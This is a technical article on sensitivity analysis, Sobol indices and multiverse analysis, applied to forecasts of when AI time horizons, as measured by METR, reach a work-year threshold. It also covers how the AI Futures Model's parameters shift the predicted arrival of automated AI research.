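# Sensitivity analysis and adversarial review of technology forecasts

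## What a technology forecast consists of and where it can fail

A technology forecast predicts when a technology will reach some level of performance, cost or use, or what level it will have reached by some date. Companies, governments and researchers make such forecasts for solar panels, batteries and computer chips. More recently they have made them for artificial intelligence, where a common question is when AI systems will automate the research that produces their successors. Most quantitative forecasts extend a past trend into the future, so they depend on which data the forecaster chose, which curve they fitted to the data, and the judgments they made where data were sparse.

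There are two broad ways to test a technology forecast. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the forecast changes when its inputs or assumptions change. In adversarial review, people whose task or inclination is to find faults examine the forecast. Both aim to separate robust conclusions, which hold under every assumption in a stated, reasonable set, from conclusions that depend on one contestable choice. Both begin by breaking the forecast into its components.

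| Part | What it is | In the example used below | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The event whose date the forecaster wants to know | AI that can do a year of skilled work | Definitional: the measured quantity is a poor stand-in for the event |
| Data | Measurements of past progress | Test results for successive AI models | Measurement: the recorded levels are wrong |
| Growth curve | The rule for extending the data | A constant doubling time | Structural: progress follows some other curve |
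| Parameters | The numbers that fix the curve | A starting level and a doubling time | Parameter: right curve, wrong numbers |
| Threshold | The level that counts as reaching the target | 2,000 hours | Definitional: the line is in the wrong place |
| Prior | Probabilities held before looking at the data | A range of plausible doubling times | Overconfidence, or a possibility left out |

### The arrival-time formula

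Suppose that a capability H stands at a level H0 today and doubles every D months. After t months it has gone through t/D doublings, so its level is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D).

To find when H reaches a threshold H*, set H(t) equal to H*, divide both sides by H0 and take the logarithm to base 2, which counts how many doublings lead from one number to another. The waiting time is

t* = D × log2(H*/H0).

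The wait until a technology reaches a threshold is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the time each one takes. If the true starting level is half the forecaster's estimate, the wait grows by one doubling time, however far away the threshold is, whereas the wait doubles if the true doubling time is twice the estimate.

### The time horizon

Many AI forecasters use H for the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025.

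METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (an average on a logarithmic scale) as the length of the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until spring 2026 had no usable timing, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those. An AI agent then attempts every task, usually six times, and the scoring program records each run as a success or a failure.

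METR next fits a logistic curve to the results of each AI. If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, the curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t),

where α reflects the general ability of the AI and β the rate at which its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the point where success and failure are equally likely. There the left side is zero, so log2(t) = α/β. At 80% the odds are four to one and the left side is about 1.39, which makes the 80% horizon shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With β at 0.69, a value chosen here for illustration, the factor is four, and an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under 7.

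The name misleads people in a few ways. A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the AI works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human in the comparison is someone with little context, such as a new hire, and an experienced member of the project would often need less time. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

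The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR had already warned that its previous task suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

### From 27 hours to a work year

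The threshold is a work year of 2,000 hours (fifty weeks of forty hours). That is about 74 times the starting horizon of 27 hours, and log2(74) is about 6.2, so reaching it takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take a little over 22 months from November 2026, putting the crossing in the autumn of 2028.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but every input can be challenged, and an error in some inputs can change the forecast much more than an error in others.

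**Measurement.** A lead developer of the time-horizon method, writing for METR, cautions that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. They were much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Its estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR obtains such intervals by resampling its tasks and refitting the curve many times, so they reflect uncertainty about how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. These wide intervals have a limited effect on the forecast arrival date, because the date depends on the logarithm of the horizon. A factor of two in the starting level shifts the date by 3.6 months, and even the full width of the Opus 4.5 interval, a factor of 11, amounts to three and a half doublings, or about a year. An error that inflates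 every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant.

The unit of measurement matters too. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how many times better one is than another. The arrival-time formula would be useless for such scores, because "doubling" would have no fixed meaning. Measuring a task's difficulty by the time humans need is meant to avoid this problem, and it does provide a scale on which ratios make sense. But equal ratios may not be equal steps for an AI. Nguyen and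 Fithian estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

**Parameters.** The doubling time deserves more suspicion than the starting level, because it is multiplied by the number of doublings remaining. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it reported doubling times of about 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At these rates, the 6.2 doublings from 27 hours to 2,000 hours take 40, 27 and 18 months respectively. Changing only the year in which the trend line begins can therefore move the arrival date by almost two years. There are reasonable arguments for a long window, which has more data and less noise, and for a short one, which is closer to present conditions. The data alone do not settle which is better.

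Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of a model rather than the values of its parameters. The running example assumes exponential growth with a constant doubling time, which METR's method of measuring horizons does not guarantee. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the logistic fits don't use the models' release dates, so the exponential pattern is an empirical regularity that appears only when someone plots the horizons against time. The pattern is more impressive as a finding because the method did not build it in, but the method also gives no reason for it to continue. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, horizons would reach the work-year threshold in about 17 months, and if growth levelled off below 2,000 hours, they would never reach it. The METR author cites a case where the stakes are larger. In the AI Futures timelines model, which simulates when AI will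 automate coding, one parameter controls how far growth outpaces an exponential, and changing it moves the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There are few data for estimating that parameter.

A forecaster can get the data, curve and parameters right and still be wrong about the event people care about, because the forecast defines a different one. The 2,000 hours in the example are hours of self-contained, automatically scored work, mostly in software, and ordinary research is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If the 50% horizon on such work is about 3 hours instead of 27, a work year is 9.4 doublings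 away, and at METR's pace the wait is 34 months instead of 22. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR obtain their human times in different ways.

The gap between benchmarks and real work looks larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after some adjustments in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes inside Google. He calculates that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too high. A constant 33-fold gap would be a modest problem for a forecaster, since it would add a delay of five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also contends that the gap is widening. If he is right, the task horizon doubles more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, and the delay grows with the distance to the threshold. The disagreement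 is then about the doubling time as well as a definition, and a few more months of company data should help to resolve it.

The choice of threshold raises a similar problem. METR originally extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours and less than ten months away. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% makes the forecast date later, by two doublings on the illustrative curve above. For very long tasks, the meaning of the threshold becomes unclear. An author writing for METR asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job independently. He sees no right answer, because the suite he describes contains no tasks that involve going back and forth with a human.

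### Priors, intervals and simulation

A single date such as "autumn 2028" does not show any of this doubt, so careful forecasters give a probability distribution instead. They usually describe its centre with the median, the date with half the probability on either side, and its width with a credible interval, a range that contains a stated share of the probability, such as 90%.

Part of that distribution comes from the prior, the probabilities that the forecaster assigns to hypotheses or parameter values before using the data at hand. A forecaster who remembers that horizons doubled every seven months for years might treat a doubling time of 3.6 months as partly a temporary burst and expect a value between the two. Another who thinks that AI is already speeding up AI research might expect a doubling time below 3.6 months. Abundant data would bring their forecasts close together, but with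 a short record the forecasts may still differ, and each can depend as much on its prior as on the measurements. The worst mistake is to give a possibility zero probability, since no amount of evidence can then raise it.

Forecasters commonly use Monte Carlo simulation to combine several uncertain inputs. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting dates approximate the distribution of the forecast. In the running example, suppose the doubling time has a median of 3.6 months and a 90% interval from 2.4 to 5.4, and the starting level has a median of 27 hours and a 90% interval from 13.5 to 54. If both follow log-normal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale) and vary independently, the median wait is still about 22 months, with a 90% credible interval of roughly 14 to 34.

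The interval covers only the uncertainties that the forecaster put into the simulation, so it does not mean there is a 90% chance that the work-year horizon arrives within those limits. Every simulated future has a constant doubling time, a threshold of 2,000 hours and a benchmark that perfectly represents real work. A more elaborate simulation with the same omissions would be no safer to read that way.

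### Challenging a forecast and scoring it

Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of AI models was doubling every seven months. At that pace, a horizon of one hour in early 2025, about the level of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have grown to about 8 hours by November 2026. The measured figure is 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the task suites differ, but the old trend was clearly too slow. Individual forecasters have also underestimated progress. A METR researcher made predictions for 2026 on 14 January of that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits them ten months before they were due because those on software engineering already looked much too conservative.

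Scores are a useful check on forecasters and their methods, but nobody can score a forecast for 2028 in 2026, and by the time the result is known, the people who relied on the forecast have already acted. A single score is also hard to interpret. A forecaster who assumes too short a doubling time and too high a threshold may get the date right because the errors cancel, and a well-made forecast with an 80% probability should still fail one time in five. Reviewers who challenge a forecast before the outcome is known have to examine its parts, by asking what other values the data could take, what other curve would fit them, and how far the date moves when an input changes.

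## How sensitivity analysis finds the inputs that matter

The simulation in the running example gave a 90% interval of roughly 14 to 34 months for the wait until AI reaches a work-year time horizon, but it did not identify which input makes the interval so wide. Andrea Saltelli, who works on the quality of mathematical models, distinguishes two tasks with Aleksankina and other colleagues in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017). An uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a prediction is, and a sensitivity analysis divides that uncertainty among the inputs. They note that modellers often confuse the two, and that economists commonly call an uncertainty analysis a sensitivity analysis.

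If one input causes most of the spread in a forecast, the forecaster should collect more data on it. If another causes almost none, the forecaster can set it to a best guess, and critics can stop arguing about it.

### Local, one-at-a-time and global analysis

Wider ranges make the running example a better test case. The starting horizon H0 stays at 27 hours. The doubling time D is equally likely to take any value from 3 to 7 months, which covers nearly all of METR's published estimates. The threshold H* ranges from 167 hours (one working month) to 20,000 hours (ten work years) and follows a log-uniform distribution, so each doubling in that range is equally likely. The number of doublings needed, N = log2(H*/27), is then uniformly distributed from 2.6 to 9.5, and the wait is D × N.

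A local sensitivity analysis measures how the forecast responds to a very small change in one input, starting from a single set of values. This is a partial derivative. In the original example, the doubling time is 3.6 months and the threshold is 2,000 hours. Raising the doubling time by 1% lengthens the wait by 0.22 months, while raising the threshold by 1% lengthens it by 0.05 months, so by this measure the doubling time is about four times as influential. But the derivative doesn't account for how uncertain each input is. The range above allows the doubling time to vary by a factor of a little over two and the threshold by a factor of 120.

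A one-at-a-time analysis uses the range of each input. The analyst sets every input to a central value, then moves each in turn to its minimum and maximum while keeping the others at their central values. With the doubling time D at 5 months and N at 6.1 (a threshold of about 1,800 hours), the central wait is 30 months. Changing only the doubling time gives waits from 18 to 43 months, while changing only the threshold gives waits from 13 to 48 months, so the threshold is now the more influential input.

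The weakness of this approach is that it leaves out some combinations of inputs. A short doubling time with a low threshold gives a wait of 8 months, and a long doubling time with a high threshold gives 67. About one in six of all possible combinations falls outside the range of 13 to 48 months. Anyone who treated that range as the bounds of the forecast would put the latest possible arrival 19 months too early.

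A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together across their full ranges and measures how much each one affects the output. A simple version is to run a Monte Carlo simulation and plot the output against each input.

### Sobol indices

The most common global measures are the Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. They start from the variance of the forecast, which is the average squared distance from its mean. The first-order index of an input x is

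S = V(E(t | x)) / V(t).

Here t is the forecast, V stands for variance and E for an average. An analyst calculates the numerator by fixing x at some value, averaging the forecast over all the other inputs, and measuring how much that average varies as x changes. The index is the share of the forecast's variance that the analyst could expect to remove by learning the true value of x. Saltelli and colleagues also interpret the index this way, assuming that the inputs vary independently.

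The running example is simple enough to work out by hand. For a fixed number of doublings, N, the average wait is 5N months, because the doubling time, D, has a mean of 5 months. N has a variance of 3.97, so the variance of 5N is 25 × 3.97, or about 99. The same calculation for D uses the mean of N, 6.08, and the variance of D, 1.33.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance (months squared) | Share |
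|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 5² × 3.97 | 99 | 65% |
| Doubling time alone | 6.08² × 1.33 | 49 | 32% |
| Interaction of the two | 1.33 × 3.97 | 5 | 3% |
| Total | | 154 | 100% |

The two inputs interact because the forecast multiplies them, so the effect of one depends on the other. An extra month per doubling delays the forecast date by less than three months when the threshold is near and by more than nine when it is far away.

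An input's total index is its first-order index plus the contribution of every interaction involving that input. It measures the share of variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every other input. The total indices here are 68% for the threshold and 35% for the doubling time, which sum to more than 100% because both include the interaction between them. The first-order index better shows where new information would help, but the total index better shows which inputs an analyst can safely ignore, because an input with a small first-order index may still matter a great deal in combination with others.

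In this example, settling the definition of the target would narrow the forecast more than measuring the trend more accurately. The standard deviation of the wait is 12.4 months. Knowing the threshold would cut it to about 7.4 months, while knowing the doubling time would cut it to about 10.2.

The starting level matters much less, because halving it adds only one doubling time to the wait. If it could also be anywhere from half to double the 27-hour estimate, it would account for about 5% of the variance. Errors in the starting level therefore tend to move the date less than errors in the slope or the threshold. The threshold dominates the example only because people disagree about it by such large factors. It is inside the same logarithm as the starting level, so changing either one by a factor of two moves the date by the same amount.

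Few models allow this kind of algebra, so analysts usually estimate the indices by simulation. They draw two independent samples of input values, A and B, with perhaps a thousand rows each. For each input, they then build a hybrid sample by copying A and replacing that input's column with the one from B. Runs from A and the hybrid differ only in that input, so the differences between their outputs give its total index. Runs from B and the hybrid share only that input, so the correlation between their outputs gives its first-order index. With k inputs and n rows, this takes n × (k + 2) runs of the model.

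### The ball inside the cube

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to argue that the case against varying one input at a time is stronger the more inputs a model has. If every input is rescaled so that its range has length one, the possible combinations of two inputs form a square, of three a cube, and of more a hypercube. A one-at-a-time analysis starts at the centre and moves at most half a unit along one axis before it returns. It therefore stays within the ball of radius ½ that touches the faces and never gets near the corners, where several inputs are extreme together.

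For k inputs, the ball fills this fraction of the cube:

π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The fraction is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. Even these figures are generous, because the analysis tries only a few points along the axes and leaves the rest of the ball empty as well.

One-at-a-time analysis can give correct results even when it leaves part of the input space unexplored. In a linear model each input has the same effect everywhere, so a few points around the centre are enough to measure it. In the running example, where the interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance, the one-at-a-time analysis ranked the two inputs correctly and got only the range wrong. But an analyst who moves one input at a time can't find out whether the inputs interact. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity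 analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only at a particular combination of conditions. Such a reaction would look safe in every one-at-a-time run.

Estimates of how often published work has this flaw vary widely. The UABDivulga article cites a survey by Saltelli and two co-authors that found it in about 96% of sensitivity analyses published in 2014. The researchers searched papers for the names of known global techniques but did not read them, so they missed simpler global methods and included papers that use the term "sensitivity analysis" loosely. The 2017 review is better evidence because its team read the papers, which were highly cited and came from 19 fields, and kept 280. Of the sensitivity analyses they could classify, 42% varied one input at a time and 58% were global. They could establish that the model was linear in fewer than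 10% of papers. Highly cited papers may well be better than average, so overall practice could be worse than the 42% figure suggests.

More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. In medicine, authors often ran a Monte Carlo simulation to find the spread of the output, then ranked the inputs with a one-at-a-time chart, although the simulation could have given them the ranking.

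Saltelli and colleagues offer several reasons why analysts tend to change only one input at a time. If only one input has moved, the analyst knows what caused the change in the result. Modellers trust their central values and don't like to stray far from them. Moving many inputs at once makes a model more likely to crash, although that is also a good way to find bugs. Finally, an honest global analysis may produce a range too wide to please whoever commissioned the forecast.

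### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* is a much larger test case. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released this version in December 2025 to predict when AI will automate its own research and what will follow. The model has 33 parameters, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a METR research note by Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the time-horizon method.

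The model has three stages, all using the same equations. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such a system would need and extends METR's trend to that level. The model converts the result into the amount of effective compute required, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and then simulates how quickly a company would reach that amount. Progress slows if supplies of chips, money or researchers grow more slowly, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the work.

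In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence. The group says that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

The automated coder's arrival date depends most on the present doubling time (D in the arrival-time formula), the required time horizon (H*), and the doubling difficulty growth factor. The third sets the shape of the curve. At a value of 1, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. Below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, which makes growth superexponential. Changing this factor can move the arrival date by two decades, from 2028 to 2049 in Kwa's note.

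The arrival-time formula can show why one parameter has so much effect. If each doubling takes g times as long as the one before, the wait for N doublings becomes D × (1 − g^N)/(1 − g), where D is now the length of the first doubling. This applies g to calendar time, whereas the AI Futures Model applies it to effective compute, but the effect is similar. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months. It compares the work-year threshold with a horizon of 125 work years, which Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, uses as his median for the requirement.

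| Change from one doubling to the next | Wait for 2,000 hours (6.2 doublings) | Wait for 250,000 hours (13.2 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 17 months | 27 months |
| No change | 22 months | 47 months |
| 10% longer | 29 months | 90 months |

The whole column spans one year with the near threshold and more than five with the far one. The shape of the curve and the height of the threshold therefore interact strongly, so a figure for the effect of either one is incomplete without the value of the other.

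Runs by Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, show the same thing in the full model. With his settings and a growth factor of 1, the automated coder arrives in 2034, whereas Kwa's range for the parameter extends to 2049. Kokotajlo's shorter required horizon than Lifland's probably explains much of the difference. Kokotajlo's main forecast, which uses superexponential growth, is about 2029, five years earlier than with a growth factor of 1. If he keeps the growth factor at 1 but shortens the present doubling time to about four months, in line with recent data, the date moves from 2034 to 2030.

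The faster doubling time brings the automated coder forward by four years under exponential growth. It cannot do the same under superexponential growth, because that would put the automated coder in 2025, and he published these runs on 30 December of that year. The two effects are not additive, so a table that varies one input at a time is misleading here.

Kokotajlo is also not sure that he should hold the other parameters fixed, because a forecaster who switches to an exponential curve has also changed what a long time horizon means, and should perhaps require a different horizon. The same doubt applies to most sensitivity analyses of this kind. Sobol indices in their usual form assume that each input varies independently. When two inputs depend on a shared judgment, the variance can no longer be clearly divided between them, and the simulation includes some combinations of values that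 nobody could consistently believe. However, the developers built in correlations between some parameters, such as those governing progress in coding and in research taste.

Inputs to one stage can also affect another. In one test of the public version, raising the growth factor from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the interval between the automated coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four years. The growth factor belongs to the first stage, but raising it delays the automated coder until a time when computing power is growing more slowly, which seems to explain most of the longer interval.

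For 33 inputs, the ball fills about 2 × 10^-16 of the cube. A Sobol analysis with a thousand rows would show how much of the spread comes from combinations of inputs. It would need 35,000 runs, or roughly ten hours at about a second per run, which is not much computing for such a widely cited forecast. Sensitivity analyses of earlier models in this field set a low standard. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a companion to a predecessor of the AI Futures Model, describes its own ranking of parameters as a superficial sensitivity analysis.

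Sensitivity analysis can show which parameter matters, but not what its value is. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's measurements and finds that exponential and superexponential growth fit them equally well, so the measurements can't determine the growth factor. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the factor, and he left the time horizon out of his own eight-parameter model. The AI Futures developers keep the time horizon and argue that growth must eventually outpace an exponential if AI is to outperform people on coding tasks of every length. The sensitivity analysis does at least show that two forecasters who disagree by twenty years may differ mainly over the growth factor and agree about chips, budgets and nearly everything else.

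### What the analyst leaves out

A sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs and ranges that its author chose. Suppose a second analyst repeats the variance calculation but considers any threshold below 1,000 hours or above 4,000 unreasonable. The threshold's share of the variance falls from 65% to 14%, and the doubling time's share rises from 32% to 85%. Both calculations are correct, but they rank the inputs differently because the analysts started with different judgments about which thresholds are plausible.

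Ranges can also be wrong by far more than anyone involved suspects. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in the United States. The safety model had 286 submodels, and a key assumption was that water would percolate through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the repository. The water must have moved at about three metres a year to carry it there in a few decades. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water was probably running through its cracks. Sampling between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year could not have revealed the error, because it came from the model's structure.

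AI forecasts are also vulnerable to errors in the model itself. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model, changes to the modelling moved its forecast more than new evidence did. Varying the old model's parameters could not have shown the effect of changing its equations. Lifland tries to allow for such errors by adjusting the model's results by hand. With his settings, the model gives a median date of late 2030 for an automated coder. He moves it to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown flaws in the model and the chance that training data will run short. He also moves his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are guesses, but leaving them out would mean assuming that the model has no flaws.

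Saltelli and his co-authors proposed sensitivity auditing as a response. It examines the whole process of building and using a model as well as the numbers in it. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) lists motivation, power relations, hidden assumptions and normative frameworks as parts of that process. The 2012 paper sets out seven rules. Auditors should check whether someone is using the mathematics to impress rather than to inform, and look for unstated assumptions and for uncertainties that someone has made artificially small. Modellers should find the sensitive assumptions before their critics do, be transparent, and make sure they are answering the right question. The last rule requires a global analysis that explores all the assumptions together and focuses on the one conclusion that matters.

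Assumption hunting is probably the most useful of these for technology forecasts. The 2012 paper describes its use on a Dutch government estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Reviewers identified 35 assumptions, and a workshop that included some of the original analysts ranked them by their likely influence on the result, then scored how well each was supported. The assumptions with the most influence had the weakest support. The most troublesome were already in figures borrowed from other disciplines before the calculation started. A forecaster who uses METR's time horizons similarly inherits judgments about which tasks to include and whose working times to count.

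Widening an input's uncertainty range needs as much justification as narrowing it. An analyst can narrow the ranges until the forecast looks precise, but an opponent can also widen them until no forecast seems possible. Saltelli and colleagues cite tobacco companies, which exaggerated the uncertainty about the harms of smoking.

Auditing also has weaknesses. It produces no index that two teams could compare, its results depend on who takes part, and its proponents support it with cases rather than trials showing that audited forecasts do better. The same small community also developed or promotes many of the global methods it recommends, and it conducted the surveys that found others' methods inadequate. The advice on auditing rests more on judgment than the geometric argument, which anyone can check without trusting that community.

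The econometrician Edward Leamer, whom the 2012 paper quotes, proposed that a conclusion is sturdy only if the set of assumptions behind it is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. In the two-input example, the waits run from 8 to 67 months, which is too wide a range for anyone planning for a particular year. The claim that AI will cross the threshold by the middle of 2032 holds for every combination, but only if the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the latest date would move to the middle of 2035.

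## How measurement and analysis choices change the data behind a forecast

The starting level and doubling time in the running example come from an analysis in which METR's researchers chose the tasks, judged how long each one takes a human and picked a curve to fit to the scores. Other researchers could have made different choices for equally good reasons. A multiverse analysis measures how much such choices change the results. The analyst lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination on the same data and reports all the results. A specification curve plots those results from lowest to highest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one.

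Four success curves, two sets of tasks and two ways of treating errors in task lengths make 16 analyses, and running them all is a multiverse analysis. A global sensitivity analysis draws its inputs from probability distributions, but analysts rarely have a distribution for a choice between two curves. The spread of results in a multiverse analysis is therefore not a credible interval. If 14 of the 16 analyses agree, their conclusion does not have a 14 in 16 chance of being right, because the analyst could have added ten more variants that supported or contradicted it. Someone also has to judge which options are defensible, since a bad one widens the spread without adding information.

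### Fitting the success curve

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR research note of March 2026, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, came close to a multiverse analysis of time horizons, but he varied most choices separately and combined only some of them. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few failures on long tasks to indicate where its success rate drops to half. Its estimated horizon therefore depends heavily on the assumed curve.

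Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on the square of β, the slope of the logistic curve. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a curve from following noise in the data, but this one was a mistake. It had no good justification and made every curve too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier ones.

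An error in the slope moves the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. Suppose we know that an AI succeeds on 65% of four-hour tasks, but we are unsure of the slope, β. If β is 0.4, the 50% horizon is 11.7 hours and the 80% horizon is 1.1 hours. If β is 0.6, the horizons are 8.2 hours and 1.6 hours.

The easiest tasks have a surprisingly large influence on the slope of the fitted logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalises confident errors heavily, which makes the fitted curve shallower. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success is penalised ten times as much as one where it predicted 50%. When Barry changed every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

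He then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Some capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for careless errors, some used curves with thicker tails, and others assumed only that the curve was smooth or declined steadily. For recent AIs, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and scored its predictions for the family he had left out. A logistic curve with a single slope for all AIs predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each AI mostly adds noise. METR's standard curve did nearly as well. This kind of test can rule out poor curves, but here several remained that give different horizons.

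### Public tasks and errors in task lengths

About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, and a company could train its AI on them, deliberately or not, so an analyst could reasonably exclude them. Excluding them changes the 50% horizon of most AIs by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The scores are probably genuine, which would mean that a handful of tasks can move a horizon by almost five hours.

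Errors in the task lengths are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of three of the task's true length. The factor is four for the expert estimates that METR uses when it has no valid timing. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable AIs. Their 80% horizons tend to be too low, because an AI that fails a long task with a short recorded length appears to have failed an easy one.

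A simple partial remedy is to treat every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowers recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Barry also used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which involves deliberately increasing the errors in the data, measuring how the result changes, and extrapolating back to estimate the result without errors.

He first estimated the variance of the existing errors. He then added random errors with λ times that variance to the task lengths, created 200 such data sets for each value of λ, and refitted the horizons. The total error variance is now 1 + λ times the original. To describe how the horizon changes, he fitted the curve

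H(λ)/H(0) = exp(cλ),

where H(0) is the horizon from the real data. Setting λ to −1 makes the total error variance zero, so the corrected horizon is H(0) × exp(−c).

For Opus 4.6, doubling the error variance lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average (c is about 0.45). Extending the same curve backwards shortens the horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. However, the method has no data for errors smaller than the real ones, which is the part of the curve that matters. The simulations also varied widely, with a 95% range from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase when the error variance was doubled. Barry could not rule out a true correction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

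### The effect on the forecast

Barry applied the noise correction to several curves, with and without the public tasks. His corrected figures and the percentage changes he gives with them are enough to construct a multiverse of 16 estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Success curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks | Private tasks, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 7.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
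| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 7.0 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic with one slope for all AIs | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 7.5 hours | 5.2 hours |

METR's standard analysis gives the highest of the 16 estimates, and the median is about 7 hours. The choice of curve changes the estimates a lot in the first column but hardly at all after the noise correction.

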